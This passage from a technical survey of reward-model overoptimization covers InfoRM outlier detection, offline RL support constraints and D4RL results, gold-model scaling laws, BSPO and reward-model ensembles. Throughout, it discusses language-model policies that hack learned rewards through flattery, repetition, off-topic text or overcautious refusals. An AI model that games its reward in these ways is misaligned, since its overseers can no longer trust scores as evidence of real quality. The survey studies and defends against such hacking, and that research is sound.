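where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the distributions of their noisy representations, and $\mathcal N(0,I)$ is a standard normal distribution. A number with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 costs 2 nats, or 0.2 in the objective at $\beta = 0.1$. The model therefore keeps a feature only if it helps to predict preferences enough to justify the cost. This is an information bottleneck.

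The researchers then compare each optimized response with ordinary responses from the reference policy. If those have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ in the representation, the Mahalanobis distance of a response at $s$ is

$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}.$$

A step of 1 counts as a distance of 10 in a direction where ordinary responses have a standard deviation of 0.1, but as only 0.2 in a direction where the standard deviation is 5. If the representations follow a normal distribution in 128 dimensions, a typical distance is 11.3, and about 1 percent of ordinary responses are farther than 13.0. Miao and colleagues flag responses beyond the 1 percent threshold and use the share flagged to measure how severe reward hacking has become.

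GPT-4 identified hacked responses by looking for heavy repetition, overcautious refusals, and content far off topic. In plots covering 15 data sets and four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the responses labeled as hacked lie far from the ordinary ones, while other optimized responses stay close. In training runs with a standard reward model, the share of flagged responses stayed low at first and then rose sharply as outliers appeared. Using this signal to decide when to stop training gave better win rates than a KL penalty in the reported tests.

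The separation depended on both the distance measure and the representation. In the comparison on Llama2-7B, the groups overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance, and nearly all cosine distances were close to zero. In the representation of a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably indicate hacking. A developer therefore cannot assume the same test will work on an existing reward model.

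The formula's 1 percent false-alarm rate is also less certain than it appears. The researchers filter out extreme ordinary responses so that the rest are closer to a normal distribution, then apply a transformation that makes hacked responses stand out. Setting the threshold on held-out ordinary responses processed the same way would control the average false-alarm rate without assuming a normal distribution.

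### A penalty on distance

Miao and colleagues also subtract a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the reward during training. On Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to one trained with InfoRM and a KL penalty in 57 percent of comparisons on helpfulness prompts, and preferred the KL policy in 13 percent. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 30 and 24 percent. The share of flagged responses also stayed low, but that is weaker evidence because training penalized the distance used to flag them.

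They argue that this penalty is equivalent to pessimism. Their proof assumes that the reward is linear in fixed features and that the two responses in each comparison are independent draws from the reference policy. In the main experiments, however, the comparisons came from Anthropic's existing preference data, and the reference policies were newer models fine-tuned on other conversations. The distance therefore measures departure from the reference policy, not from the rated data.

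Independence matters too, because the two responses answer the same prompt. Suppose every reply is in the language of its prompt, either French or English. Every comparison is then within one language, so the ratings contain no information about which language is better. But language varies widely across the pooled responses, so a French reply to an English prompt may not be an outlier in the direction that represents language.

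Compression can also hide how a response differs from the rated data. In the earlier case where every rated response was polite, politeness would not help predict the ratings, so the bottleneck could discard it. A rude response could then have an ordinary representation and a high score. GPT-4's three patterns would not detect that response either, or a fluent false answer or a flattering one.

### Outlier status and reward error

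The InfoRM experiments compared outliers with the responses GPT-4 labeled as hacked, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that they had no gold reward. The labeling prompt covers a response's content but not its score. A repetitive response that the reward model correctly scored low would still count as hacked, so even a perfect match with the labels would not show that outliers have large reward errors. *Pessimism's Paradox*, the 2026 experiment described earlier, did not measure errors against raters either.

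Miao and colleagues measured reward accuracy separately, on benchmarks where the preferred response is known. With Llama2-7B, InfoRM was correct in 68.7 percent of cases on Reward Bench, compared with 64.9 percent for a standard reward model, and in 46.9 percent on TruthfulQA, compared with 40.6 percent. On new comparisons from the training data sets, the two models were about equally accurate. These figures are averages over whole benchmarks, but sorting the same responses by Mahalanobis distance would show directly whether the reward model makes more mistakes as distance grows.

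## Offline reinforcement learning benchmarks for support constraints and pessimism

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed record of states, actions, rewards and next states, so the policy cannot try anything new during training. Most tasks in the standard benchmarks involve simulated robots that run or find their way through a maze. Researchers can therefore test the finished policy in the simulator and measure its true reward, which was impossible in the InfoRM experiments.

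### How errors at unseen actions spread

Many offline methods learn a value $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on. Ordinary Q-learning fits this value to the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The record supplies the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, but the second term is the network's own estimate. Building estimates on other estimates is called bootstrapping. The maximum runs over all actions, including those that nobody tried in $s'$. If ten untried actions are all worth 0 and the network's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 1.5. The error then spreads to earlier steps in the record. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an overestimate of 10 adds 9.9 to the value one step earlier and 8.2 to the value twenty steps earlier.

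An agent that can act would try the overrated action, receive less reward than it expected and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't try the action. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained a standard algorithm to control a simulated one-legged hopper from three datasets: an expert's actions, a million steps of noisy exploration, and the live data of a second agent that was learning at the same time. In all three cases the offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. In the third case, both agents trained with the same algorithm on the same data, and the only difference was that the second agent's actions had produced the data.

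In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained another standard algorithm on expert data from a running robot. The algorithm's estimated values were enormous, but its true returns were negative, and more data of the same kind did not close the gap.

### Matching the data or staying in its support

One remedy is to keep the policy's action probabilities close to those in the record. Kumar and colleagues argue that this is stricter than necessary. Suppose the record contains ten equally common actions in every state, only one of which is right. A limit of 0.5 nats of KL divergence from the data lets the policy choose the right action about half the time. A support constraint with a threshold of 5 percent allows all ten actions, so the policy can choose the right one every time. If the task takes ten right actions in a row,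 the policy with the KL limit succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts, while the policy with the support constraint can succeed every time.

The difference disappears with expert data. If the expert takes the right action 95 percent of the time, a policy that always takes it is only 0.05 nats away, well within the limit. Support constraints therefore matter most when the data come from random or mediocre behavior.

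A support threshold of $\epsilon$ caps the density ratio at $1/\epsilon$ per step, but the ratios multiply over a task, as they do for quantilizers, so the bound loosens as the task gets longer.

Kumar and colleagues prove a bound that includes both sides of this trade-off. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the expected loss against the best policy is at most $9{,}900\,C\delta + 100\,\alpha$, where $\delta$ is the average error in a single update, $C$ measures how far the allowed policies can stray from the states in the data, and $\alpha$ measures how much the constraint excludes good behavior. A lower threshold raises $C$ and reduces $\alpha$. They also bound $C$ for a support constraint. If the rarest state that allowed policies can reach makes up a thousandth of the data and the threshold is $\epsilon = 0.1$, that bound is about 89,000 times the value of $C$ for the data-collecting policy, so the theorem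 is far too loose to certify a policy.

### Constraining the actions

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), from Fujimoto and colleagues, restricts the maximum to recorded actions:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'\,:\,(s',a')\in\mathcal B} Q(s',a')\Big),$$

where $\mathcal B$ is the record and $\eta$ the learning rate. In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, if every next state in the record also appears there as a starting point or ends the episode, this rule provably finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. A single recorded transition is enough to learn what an action does, because the record contains its true reward and its true next state.

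Real-valued states almost never repeat, so the practical version trains a generative model to produce $n$ actions that resemble those in the data. A second network shifts each action by at most $\Phi$, and the policy takes the one with the highest value. The method is imitation when $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as both grow.

BEAR, an algorithm by Kumar and colleagues, trains several value networks and chooses the policy that maximizes their lowest estimate, $\min_j Q_j(s,a)$, among policies that stay in the support. It enforces this constraint by limiting the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance computed from samples of two distributions. With unlimited samples, this distance is zero only if the distributions are identical, so limiting it only loosely approximates a support constraint.

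*Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces SPOT, which estimates the density $\beta(a\mid s)$ of the recorded actions with a variational autoencoder. The policy maximizes $Q(s,a) + \lambda \log \beta(a\mid s)$. The log-density term favors common actions over rarer ones even within the support. At $\lambda = 1$, an action with ten times the density of another gets a bonus 2.3 higher. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes that preference by applying a fixed penalty to actions outside the support and none to actions inside it.

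### Lowering the values, or never asking for them

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou, Tucker and Levine introduced in 2020, leaves the policy free and changes the values. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\kappa\Big(\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb E_{a\sim\beta}\,Q(s,a)\Big).$$

The first term is a soft maximum over all actions, and the second is the average over recorded ones. If a recorded action has value 1 and an unseen one has value 5, minimizing the penalty pushes the unseen action's value down and the recorded action's value up with equal force. The size of the deduction depends on the coefficient $\kappa$ and on training. The proofs for lower confidence bounds require a calibrated margin, which $\kappa$ does not provide.

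Implicit Q-learning (IQL), published by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine in 2021, never evaluates an unseen action during training. It fits a state value $V(s)$ to the values of recorded actions with an asymmetric squared error that weights underestimates by $\tau$ and overestimates by $1-\tau$. If a state has two equally common recorded actions worth 0 and 10, then $V(s)$ is 7 at $\tau = 0.7$ and 9 at $\tau = 0.9$. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V(s)$ approaches the best recorded value without IQL having to take a maximum. The target for $Q$ is $r + \gamma V(s')$, and the policy imitates recorded actions, with more weight on those whose value exceeds $V(s)$.

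MOReL (Kidambi and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to an explicit checked region. It trains several models of the environment on the recorded data and marks a state–action pair as unknown if their predictions disagree by more than a threshold. It then trains the policy inside the learned model, where any unknown pair ends the episode with a large penalty, which discourages the policy from leaving the known region. However, models trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong.

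### Methods based on the convex hull

All of these methods treat unseen actions as dangerous, but Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, started from the observation that some are not. In small tasks where an agent moves along a line, the learned values were accurate inside the convex hull of the recorded state–action pairs and just beyond it, but often inaccurate farther away.

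DOGE trains a function $g(s,a)$ instead of computing a hull. The function is trained on random actions to predict their average distance to the recorded actions in similar states. The policy then maximizes $Q$ while keeping its average $g$ no higher than the average $g$ over the recorded data.

Suppose the recorded actions in some state are −1 and 1, equally common. Every action between them has an average distance of 1 from the recorded actions, which is also the limit, so the allowed region is exactly the hull. If −1, 0 and 1 are equally common, the limit is 8/9 and the rule applied to that state allows only actions between −2/3 and 2/3, which excludes two of the three recorded actions. The middle of a hull can also be unsafe, as when −1 and 1 steer left and right around an obstacle and 0 drives into it.

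The supporting theorem assumes a very wide network whose output stays close to linear in its parameters during training. The theorem bounds how far the network's value at a new point can differ from its value at the nearest recorded point. As with the balls around rated points, this bound limits the error only if the true value also changes slowly.

Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood*, extend the region to points within a fixed distance of the hull. One of their two "safety guarantees" is that a continuous value function is uniformly continuous there. This is true of a continuous function on any closed and bounded set, so it gives no reason to prefer the hull. Their algorithm, SQOG, adds noise $\xi$ to recorded actions and includes the term

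$$\big(Q(s,a+\xi) - Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

in the training loss, adjusting only the value at the noisy action. In practice the region consists of small neighborhoods around recorded actions. Yao and colleagues call computing the hull itself "impractical and unnecessary".

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization*, combine this idea with IQL. Their method, CSDG, uses the target

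$$r + \gamma\big[V(s') + \lambda\,(\tilde Q(s') - V(s'))\big],$$

where $\tilde Q$ averages the values of two noisy versions of the action that the current policy would take. At $\lambda = 0$ the target relies only on recorded actions, and the main experiments use $\lambda = 0.25$. The noise surrounds the policy's action, so it stays near the data only if the policy does. A separate imitation term in the policy's loss encourages this.

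### Scores on D4RL

D4RL is the standard benchmark for these methods. On its scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The table averages results over nine data sets, which pair each of three running or hopping robots with each of three mixtures of mediocre, practice and expert data, and over six data sets in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze. The DOGE and SQOG scores come from their own papers and the rest from Yang and colleagues.

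| Method | Treatment of unseen actions | Locomotion | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | copies the record | 51.6 | 20.6 |
| BEAR | approximate support constraint | 34.3 | 23.7 |
| BCQ | chooses among generated look-alikes | 72.0 | 23.8 |
| CQL | lowers their values | 75.4 | 36.3 |
| IQL | never evaluates them | 76.9 | 65.4 |
| SPOT | density penalty | 85.9 | 59.9 |
| DOGE | limit on average distance | 81.0 | 67.2 |
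| SQOG | copies values from nearby recorded actions | 87.7 | not reported |
| CSDG | adds part of the value of nearby actions | 91.1 | 74.3 |

The BEAR paper makes the strongest argument for support constraints, but its algorithm has the lowest locomotion score. BEAR beat BCQ on average only on data from random policies, by 13.3 to 7.5 in the scores that the DOGE paper lists. That fits the example with ten equally common actions. SPOT's much higher locomotion score suggests that BEAR does poorly because of how it estimates the support, although the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

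Small differences in the table mean little. The DOGE paper reports an average of 49.6 for CQL on the maze tasks, 13 points more than Yang and colleagues report. That gap is larger than CSDG's 9-point lead over IQL on the same tasks. The ranking also changes with the data. On random data from the hopping robot, CSDG scores 8.2 and DOGE 21.1.

### Actions near the data or only in it

Comparing whole algorithms cannot isolate the benefit of nearby actions, because each paper changes several components at once. Two comparisons come closer.

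SQOG uses nearly the same policy loss as the earlier TD3+BC, which maximizes value while imitating the recorded actions. The main addition is the smoothing term. Over 12 locomotion data sets, the average score rises from 58.2 to 70.7. More than half of the gain comes from two data sets for the hopping robot, where scores rise from about 60 to about 100. In a separate test on a balancing task, Yao and colleagues compared learned values with true returns from simulation in two common states. SQOG's estimates for rarely recorded actions were mostly closer to the true returns than TD3+BC's.

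Yang and colleagues added their correction to IQL, which otherwise uses only recorded actions. Scores improved on all nine locomotion data sets, and the average rose from 76.9 to 84.1. The complete CSDG method scores 91.1, so the correction accounts for about half of its lead over IQL. Other differences, such as a policy loss that directly maximizes the learned value, may account for the rest.

Of the four noise sizes tested on eight data sets, the second smallest gave the best averages. On the two largest mazes it scored 58.6, compared with 45.9 for less noise and about 40 for more. Nearby actions are therefore useful only within a certain distance, which researchers found by measuring the true reward.

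The DOGE paper reports a test that removed two small areas of data from the critical path through a maze, so recorded actions alone should not be enough to get through it. The scores of TD3+BC, CQL and IQL fell sharply, while DOGE stayed competitive. This is a favorable case for interpolation because the gaps were close to the remaining data and movement works the same way on both sides of them.

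### Certifying the training data

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) uses a learned score to select data, then tests the selection with a finite-sample guarantee. Each of its 15 main tasks has a cost, such as time spent too close to a hazard, and a budget of 20 or 25 per episode. A network learns to score states from comparisons of short clips, using the Bradley–Terry model on the sum of each clip's scores. The method ranks whole episodes by average score, keeps those above a threshold, and trains a policy to imitate them.

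To choose the threshold, the procedure draws 200 episodes at random from the full record and checks whether each exceeded its budget. Suppose a threshold selects 300 episodes, including 30 of the 200 checked. If more than a quarter of the selection were unsafe, it would contain at least 76 unsafe episodes. The chance of finding four or fewer among the 30 would then be at most 8 percent, and the chance of finding five or fewer would be at most 18 percent. With a permitted error rate of 10 percent, the test therefore certifies the selection if at most four of the 30 are unsafe. The procedure starts with the strictest threshold, relaxes it until a test fails, and returns the last threshold that passed.

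The theorem guarantees at most a 10 percent chance that the procedure will certify a selection that is more than a quarter unsafe. This guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the score. When Haroon and Fleming flipped up to 30 percent of the comparisons, selections became less pure, but the rate of false certificates stayed within the limit. A bad score mostly leads the procedure to refuse a certificate. The procedure certified only four of the 15 main tasks and returned a cautious selection without a certificate for the rest.

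The limit does not apply to the error rate among issued certificates. On the HalfCheetah task, the procedure issued a certificate in 24 percent of repeated draws, and 20 percent of those certificates were wrong. On Ant, it issued one in less than 1 percent of draws, and all of those certificates were wrong.

Even a correct certificate describes the training data, not the policy. An imitating policy's mistakes can compound and take it outside the selected episodes, where its behavior can incur high costs. On the Swimmer task, 14.5 percent of the episodes in an uncertified selection were unsafe, which was below the target, yet the resulting policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. On two other tasks, policies that imitated only episodes known to be safe still exceeded the budget.

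Haroon and Fleming therefore measured the policies separately. They used 100 simulated episodes per trained policy to calculate upper confidence limits on the chance that an episode exceeds its budget. Pooled over all 15 tasks, including the uncertified ones, the limit is 0.224 for their method, 0.243 for imitating all episodes known to be safe, and 0.627 for imitating the whole record. The individual limits range from 0.005 to 0.867. The method met the benchmark's own criterion, an average cost within budget, on 12 of the 15 tasks.

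Methods that optimize reward more strongly need data with fewer unsafe episodes. Haroon and Fleming repeated the selection with a looser target of 40 percent unsafe episodes. Imitation stayed within budget on 22 of 24 selections. On every navigation task, a method that optimizes for high reward exceeded the budget on at least one selection, because unsafe episodes often earn more reward and the method favors them.

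### Transfer to learned rewards

The D4RL experiments support staying near the data when the recorded rewards are correct and the errors are in the learned value. In that setting, each recorded transition corrects the value network with a true reward. A reward model gets no such correction once training ends, and its errors can lie well inside the support. BCQ, SPOT and IQL would all permit more of the flattery that raters overrated in the earlier example.

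Bootstrapping error also disappears when a policy gives one response per prompt, because there is no next state. BCQ with $\Phi = 0$ then becomes best-of-N selection from a model of the rated responses, and IQL becomes imitation of rated responses weighted by score. Best-of-N still favors overrated responses, as the earlier bounds showed. Much of the improvement on D4RL may therefore come from reducing bootstrapping error, which single-response training does not have. This error can return when an agent learns the value of long tasks from a fixed record.

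These benchmarks also have simpler geometry than language. An action is a list of three to eight numbers, and changing a motor force slightly usually changes the effect only slightly, so an action with a little noise added should have a similar value. Words can't be changed by small amounts in this way, and an embedding with noise added may not correspond to any text. Support constraints are easier to transfer to language than hull methods because they need only probabilities, and researchers have tried behavior-supported optimization directly on language models.

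The last difference is in how researchers choose settings. CSDG's noise levels and mixing weights vary by task, and researchers justify them with scores from the simulator's true reward. A developer who used the learned reward to tune a constraint would tend to choose the loosest one, since a looser constraint allows a higher learned reward. To choose well, the developer would need new human ratings of the optimized policy's behavior.

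Certified Safety Curation is the closest of these experiments to the reward-model problem, because its score comes from comparisons. When the researchers used an existing method to train policies directly on the same comparisons, the policies stayed within budget on only four of 15 tasks, compared with 12 for selection followed by imitation. But the researchers generated the comparisons from the true costs, so the result doesn't show how human raters' errors would affect the method. A classifier trained on 200 yes-or-no labels alone did nearly as well as the comparisons, with 11 safe tasks. The test is the part that transfers most directly to reward models. A developer could use a reward model to select responses for fine-tuning, have people check a random sample of the pool, and certify the share of bad responses in the selection without assuming that the reward model is accurate.

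## Language-model experiments with a model standing in for human raters

A simulator can compute a robot's true reward automatically. For a language model, each measurement requires a human judgment, and tracking the true reward over a whole training run requires many thousands of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided collecting these judgments by replacing the human raters with a large reward model. Most later experiments on overoptimization copy their design.

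### The gold-model design

The large model, called the gold model, first compares pairs of responses. A smaller proxy trains on these comparisons, an optimizer maximizes the proxy's score, and the gold model then scores the optimized responses. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter gold model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred, and the researchers held back a tenth of these pairs for testing.

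The gold model's scores are correct by definition, so the design measures extrapolation error and leaves out rater error. It may also understate extrapolation error, because the proxy and the gold model are both language models with similar training, and the proxy may generalize more like the gold model than like a person. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to human raters.

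### Gold reward against distance

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They fitted one curve to best-of-N selection and another to reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ in the first formula, gold reward peaks at 4 nats, which corresponds to about 150 candidates, and returns to its starting level at 16 nats. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ in the second formula, it peaks at 7.4 nats and returns to its starting level at about 55 nats.

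The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, or 6 nats. They then extended the experiments to 60,000 candidates, or 10 nats, and the formula predicted the results well. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies reached a higher peak gold reward. More comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Training for four passes over the same comparisons did not raise the gold reward, whereas using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

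Reinforcement learning moved much farther in KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so a safe distance found for one optimizer does not apply to the other. A KL penalty did not change the gold reward at a given distance. It only made the run settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also considered why gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed. Gold reward then rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. If the two variances are equal, it rises half as much. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to responses leaving the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond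 the point where it helps. A boundary around the rated data could prevent this fall, but not the shortfall caused by noise, which also occurs among familiar responses.

Fresh ratings should delay the fall in gold reward. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round and the distances $d$ add up, splitting a run into $k$ rounds, each with a newly trained proxy, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold reward. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it. In the second example above, four rounds would raise the gold reward at 7.4 nats from 1.36 to 3.24.

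The curve for reinforcement learning also describes methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold reward. The curve fitted the resulting win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence.

### How far the ratings allow a policy to move

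Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$ nats, no policy can beat the reference policy by more than

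$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term arises because, in this model, ratings of one response carry no information about any other, so a policy can do better than average only by picking rated responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The best of $m$ normal draws exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. With $m = 2pM$ and $p = 0.01$, 600 comparisons limit the gain to $2.3\sigma$, and 300,000 comparisons limit it to $4.2\sigma$. With 300,000 comparisons, raising the KL limit above 8.7 nats cannot raise the bound.

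This is a reason to set the KL limit according to the logarithm of the number of ratings. Under the independence assumption, the checked region contains only the rated responses. This is the opposite extreme from a linear reward, where a few ratings can determine the score everywhere. A real reward model generalizes, so the formula's constants should not be taken literally. A developer also cannot look up $p$.

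To test the shape of the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variance in these peaks, compared with 99.0 percent for $\log M$, 80.3 percent for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1 percent for $M$. Increasing $M$ therefore brought strongly diminishing returns, but the results for this proxy hardly separate the first two formulas. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, the predicted formula fitted significantly better than the others.

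The researchers located each peak with the gold model, which a developer with human raters would not have.

### Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization

Distance from the starting policy is only an indirect measure of what the rated data cover. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models the rated data directly and constrains the policy to their support. The method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), works token by token. Let $s$ be the prompt and the text so far, and let $\mu(a \mid s)$ be the probability that token $a$ comes next in the rated data. A token is supported if this probability is positive, and a response is supported if all its tokens are.

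To estimate $\mu$, Dai and colleagues gave the reward model two output layers, one for the score and one for the next token. They trained it on the usual comparison loss plus 0.01 times a next-token prediction loss on the same data. Adding the next-token loss had almost no effect on how accurately the model predicted preferences.

BSPO then changes how the policy's value network learns. The modified Bellman operator keeps the ordinary target for supported tokens and replaces it with the lowest possible value for all others:

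$$\mathcal T Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q(s',a') & \text{if } \mu(a\mid s) > 0,\\[2pt] Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the proxy scores a reply 5 if it continues with a common word and 9 if it continues with a token that never followed such text in the rated data. Ordinary training favors the second token. BSPO replaces that token's value with −15, the figure used in the main experiments, so the policy learns to avoid it.

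Dai and colleagues prove that applying this operator repeatedly leads to the same set of values from any starting values. If a policy uses only supported tokens, those tokens have the same values as in ordinary training, so the method adds no pessimism inside the support. Repeatedly choosing the highest-valued token in every state and then recomputing the values improves the policy each round until it is the best one in the support.

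In these theorems, "best" means highest proxy reward. The theorems guarantee that BSPO stays within the support, but also that it optimizes the proxy there as far as possible. If raters rewarded flattery and the reward model learned to do the same, the ideal version of the algorithm would find the most flattering reply within the support.

### The probability threshold

Next-token probabilities are never exactly zero, so the practical algorithm needs a threshold. An appendix to the paper sets it at 0.0001. Thresholds of 0.00001 and 0.000001 also worked, while 0.001 and 0.0000001 led to slower improvement.

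A higher threshold marks more ordinary replies as unsupported. If tokens below the threshold made up just 0.5 percent of ordinary text, 63 percent of 200-token replies would contain at least one. A lower threshold, however, accepts more tokens that are rare for good reason.

Any fixed threshold also applies to each token separately. A reply of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.0002, can therefore count as supported even though its total probability is below $10^{-739}$. The density ratio between the policy and the rated data can reach $10^4$ per token, or $10^{800}$ for the whole reply. The coverage bounds described earlier therefore certify nothing about a policy just because it satisfies this constraint, and experiments are needed to show whether the constraint is useful.

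### Reward accuracy inside and outside the support

In the main experiments, the gold model had 8 billion parameters and trained on 57,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. It relabeled 30,000 comparisons for three proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The starting policy was Alpaca-7B.

Dai and colleagues first tested whether the support is related to reward error. They collected responses during ordinary reinforcement learning and paired each with the starting policy's response to the same prompt. They then counted how often the proxy and the gold model ranked the same response higher. The table gives the results of three runs.

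| Run | Supported responses | Unsupported responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% |

This experiment is closer to a test of a checked region than the other experiments on text described so far, because it compares reward accuracy on the two sides of a boundary. The gap appears in every run and ranges from 9 to 18 percentage points. Part of it may reflect the stage of training, because unsupported responses became more common as training went on, and the optimizer has selected late responses most strongly for high proxy scores. Comparing supported and unsupported responses from the same training step would separate the two effects.

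Even inside the support, the proxy was wrong about roughly one pair in four, which is similar to its error rate on ordinary test data. The boundary therefore encloses the region where the proxy is about as accurate as usual.

### BSPO against KL penalties and ensembles

With all three proxies, BSPO's gold reward kept rising through training and ended higher than that of the other methods. Most runs that used standard reinforcement learning, a KL penalty or an ensemble of four reward models overoptimized. The number of unsupported tokens per response stayed low under BSPO and rose sharply in runs that overoptimized. As with the Mahalanobis penalty, the low count is weak evidence on its own, because BSPO's training penalized those tokens.

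BSPO also moved farther from the starting policy than the KL-penalized runs could before their gold reward fell. This makes sense because UltraFeedback includes responses from GPT-4, so a policy can move far from Alpaca-7B and still produce text like that in the rated data.

A further test used GPT-4o as the judge and a proxy trained on UltraFeedback's original labels. After 158 training steps, BSPO's responses won 61.5 percent of comparisons against the starting policy. An ensemble that used its lowest score won 51.8 percent, and standard reinforcement learning won 46.8 percent, down from 50.8 percent halfway through training.

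### Unfamiliar prompts

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a new prompt may have no response that the reward model can score reliably. The next-token model does not solve this problem, because it estimates $\mu$ for every prompt, even one unlike any in the rated data. Suppose all the rated prompts ask for recipes or travel advice, and a user then asks about drug doses. Common words still get high probabilities after a medical question, so a fluent answer can count as fully supported even though no rater has judged a medical claim. Catching such cases would require a separate check on prompts.

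The support is also a poor guide to content. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" replaces one common token with another, so both versions are likely to be supported, but the difference may matter more to a rater than anything else in the reply.

### Disagreement among reward models

A developer can train several reward models instead of modeling the data, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of error. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to combine the models' scores. The first takes the mean, worst-case optimization takes the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the mean minus a coefficient $\lambda$ times the variance.

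Suppose three models score a response at 9, 2 and 1. The mean is 4, so one faulty model has raised the score considerably. The lowest score is 1, and the uncertainty-weighted score with $\lambda = 0.1$ is 2.7. If all three models give a score of 9, every rule returns 9.

An ensemble's lowest score does not overrate a response as long as at least one model does not overrate it. This is a weaker form of the condition in the pessimism proof, and ordinary training does not guarantee it. In the BSPO experiments, for example, the four reward models in each ensemble learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random seed, so a pattern such as "longer is better" could mislead all four. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that policies still exploit misleading features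 when every member of the ensemble relies on them.

Scoring with an ensemble also multiplies the memory and computing time required. For this reason, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) estimates uncertainty from a single reward model. Its method, AdvPO, estimates the uncertainty in the final layer's weights from the last-layer features of the reward model's training data, then trains the policy against a pessimistic reward from the resulting confidence region.

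This is close to the confidence ellipsoid for linear rewards, with the network's features in place of known ones. It shares the ellipsoid's main weakness, which is that uncertainty about the weights cannot distinguish a polite response from a rude one if the network gives both the same features.

### The certified sign-preservation radius

In GRPO, a response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, and the sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. Ono and colleagues (2026) ask how much the reward model would have to change to flip that sign. Their method needs neither an ensemble nor the reward model's training data.

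If $h_j$ contains the last-layer features of response $j$, $\bar h$ is the group's average and $A_j$ is the advantage, the certified sign-preservation radius is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}.$$

Changing the final layer's weights by less than $\Delta_j$ cannot flip the sign of the advantage. A response with an advantage of 2 at a distance of 10 from the average features has a radius of 0.2, while one with an advantage of 0.5 at a distance of 1 has a radius of 0.5, so the response with the smaller advantage has the more stable sign.

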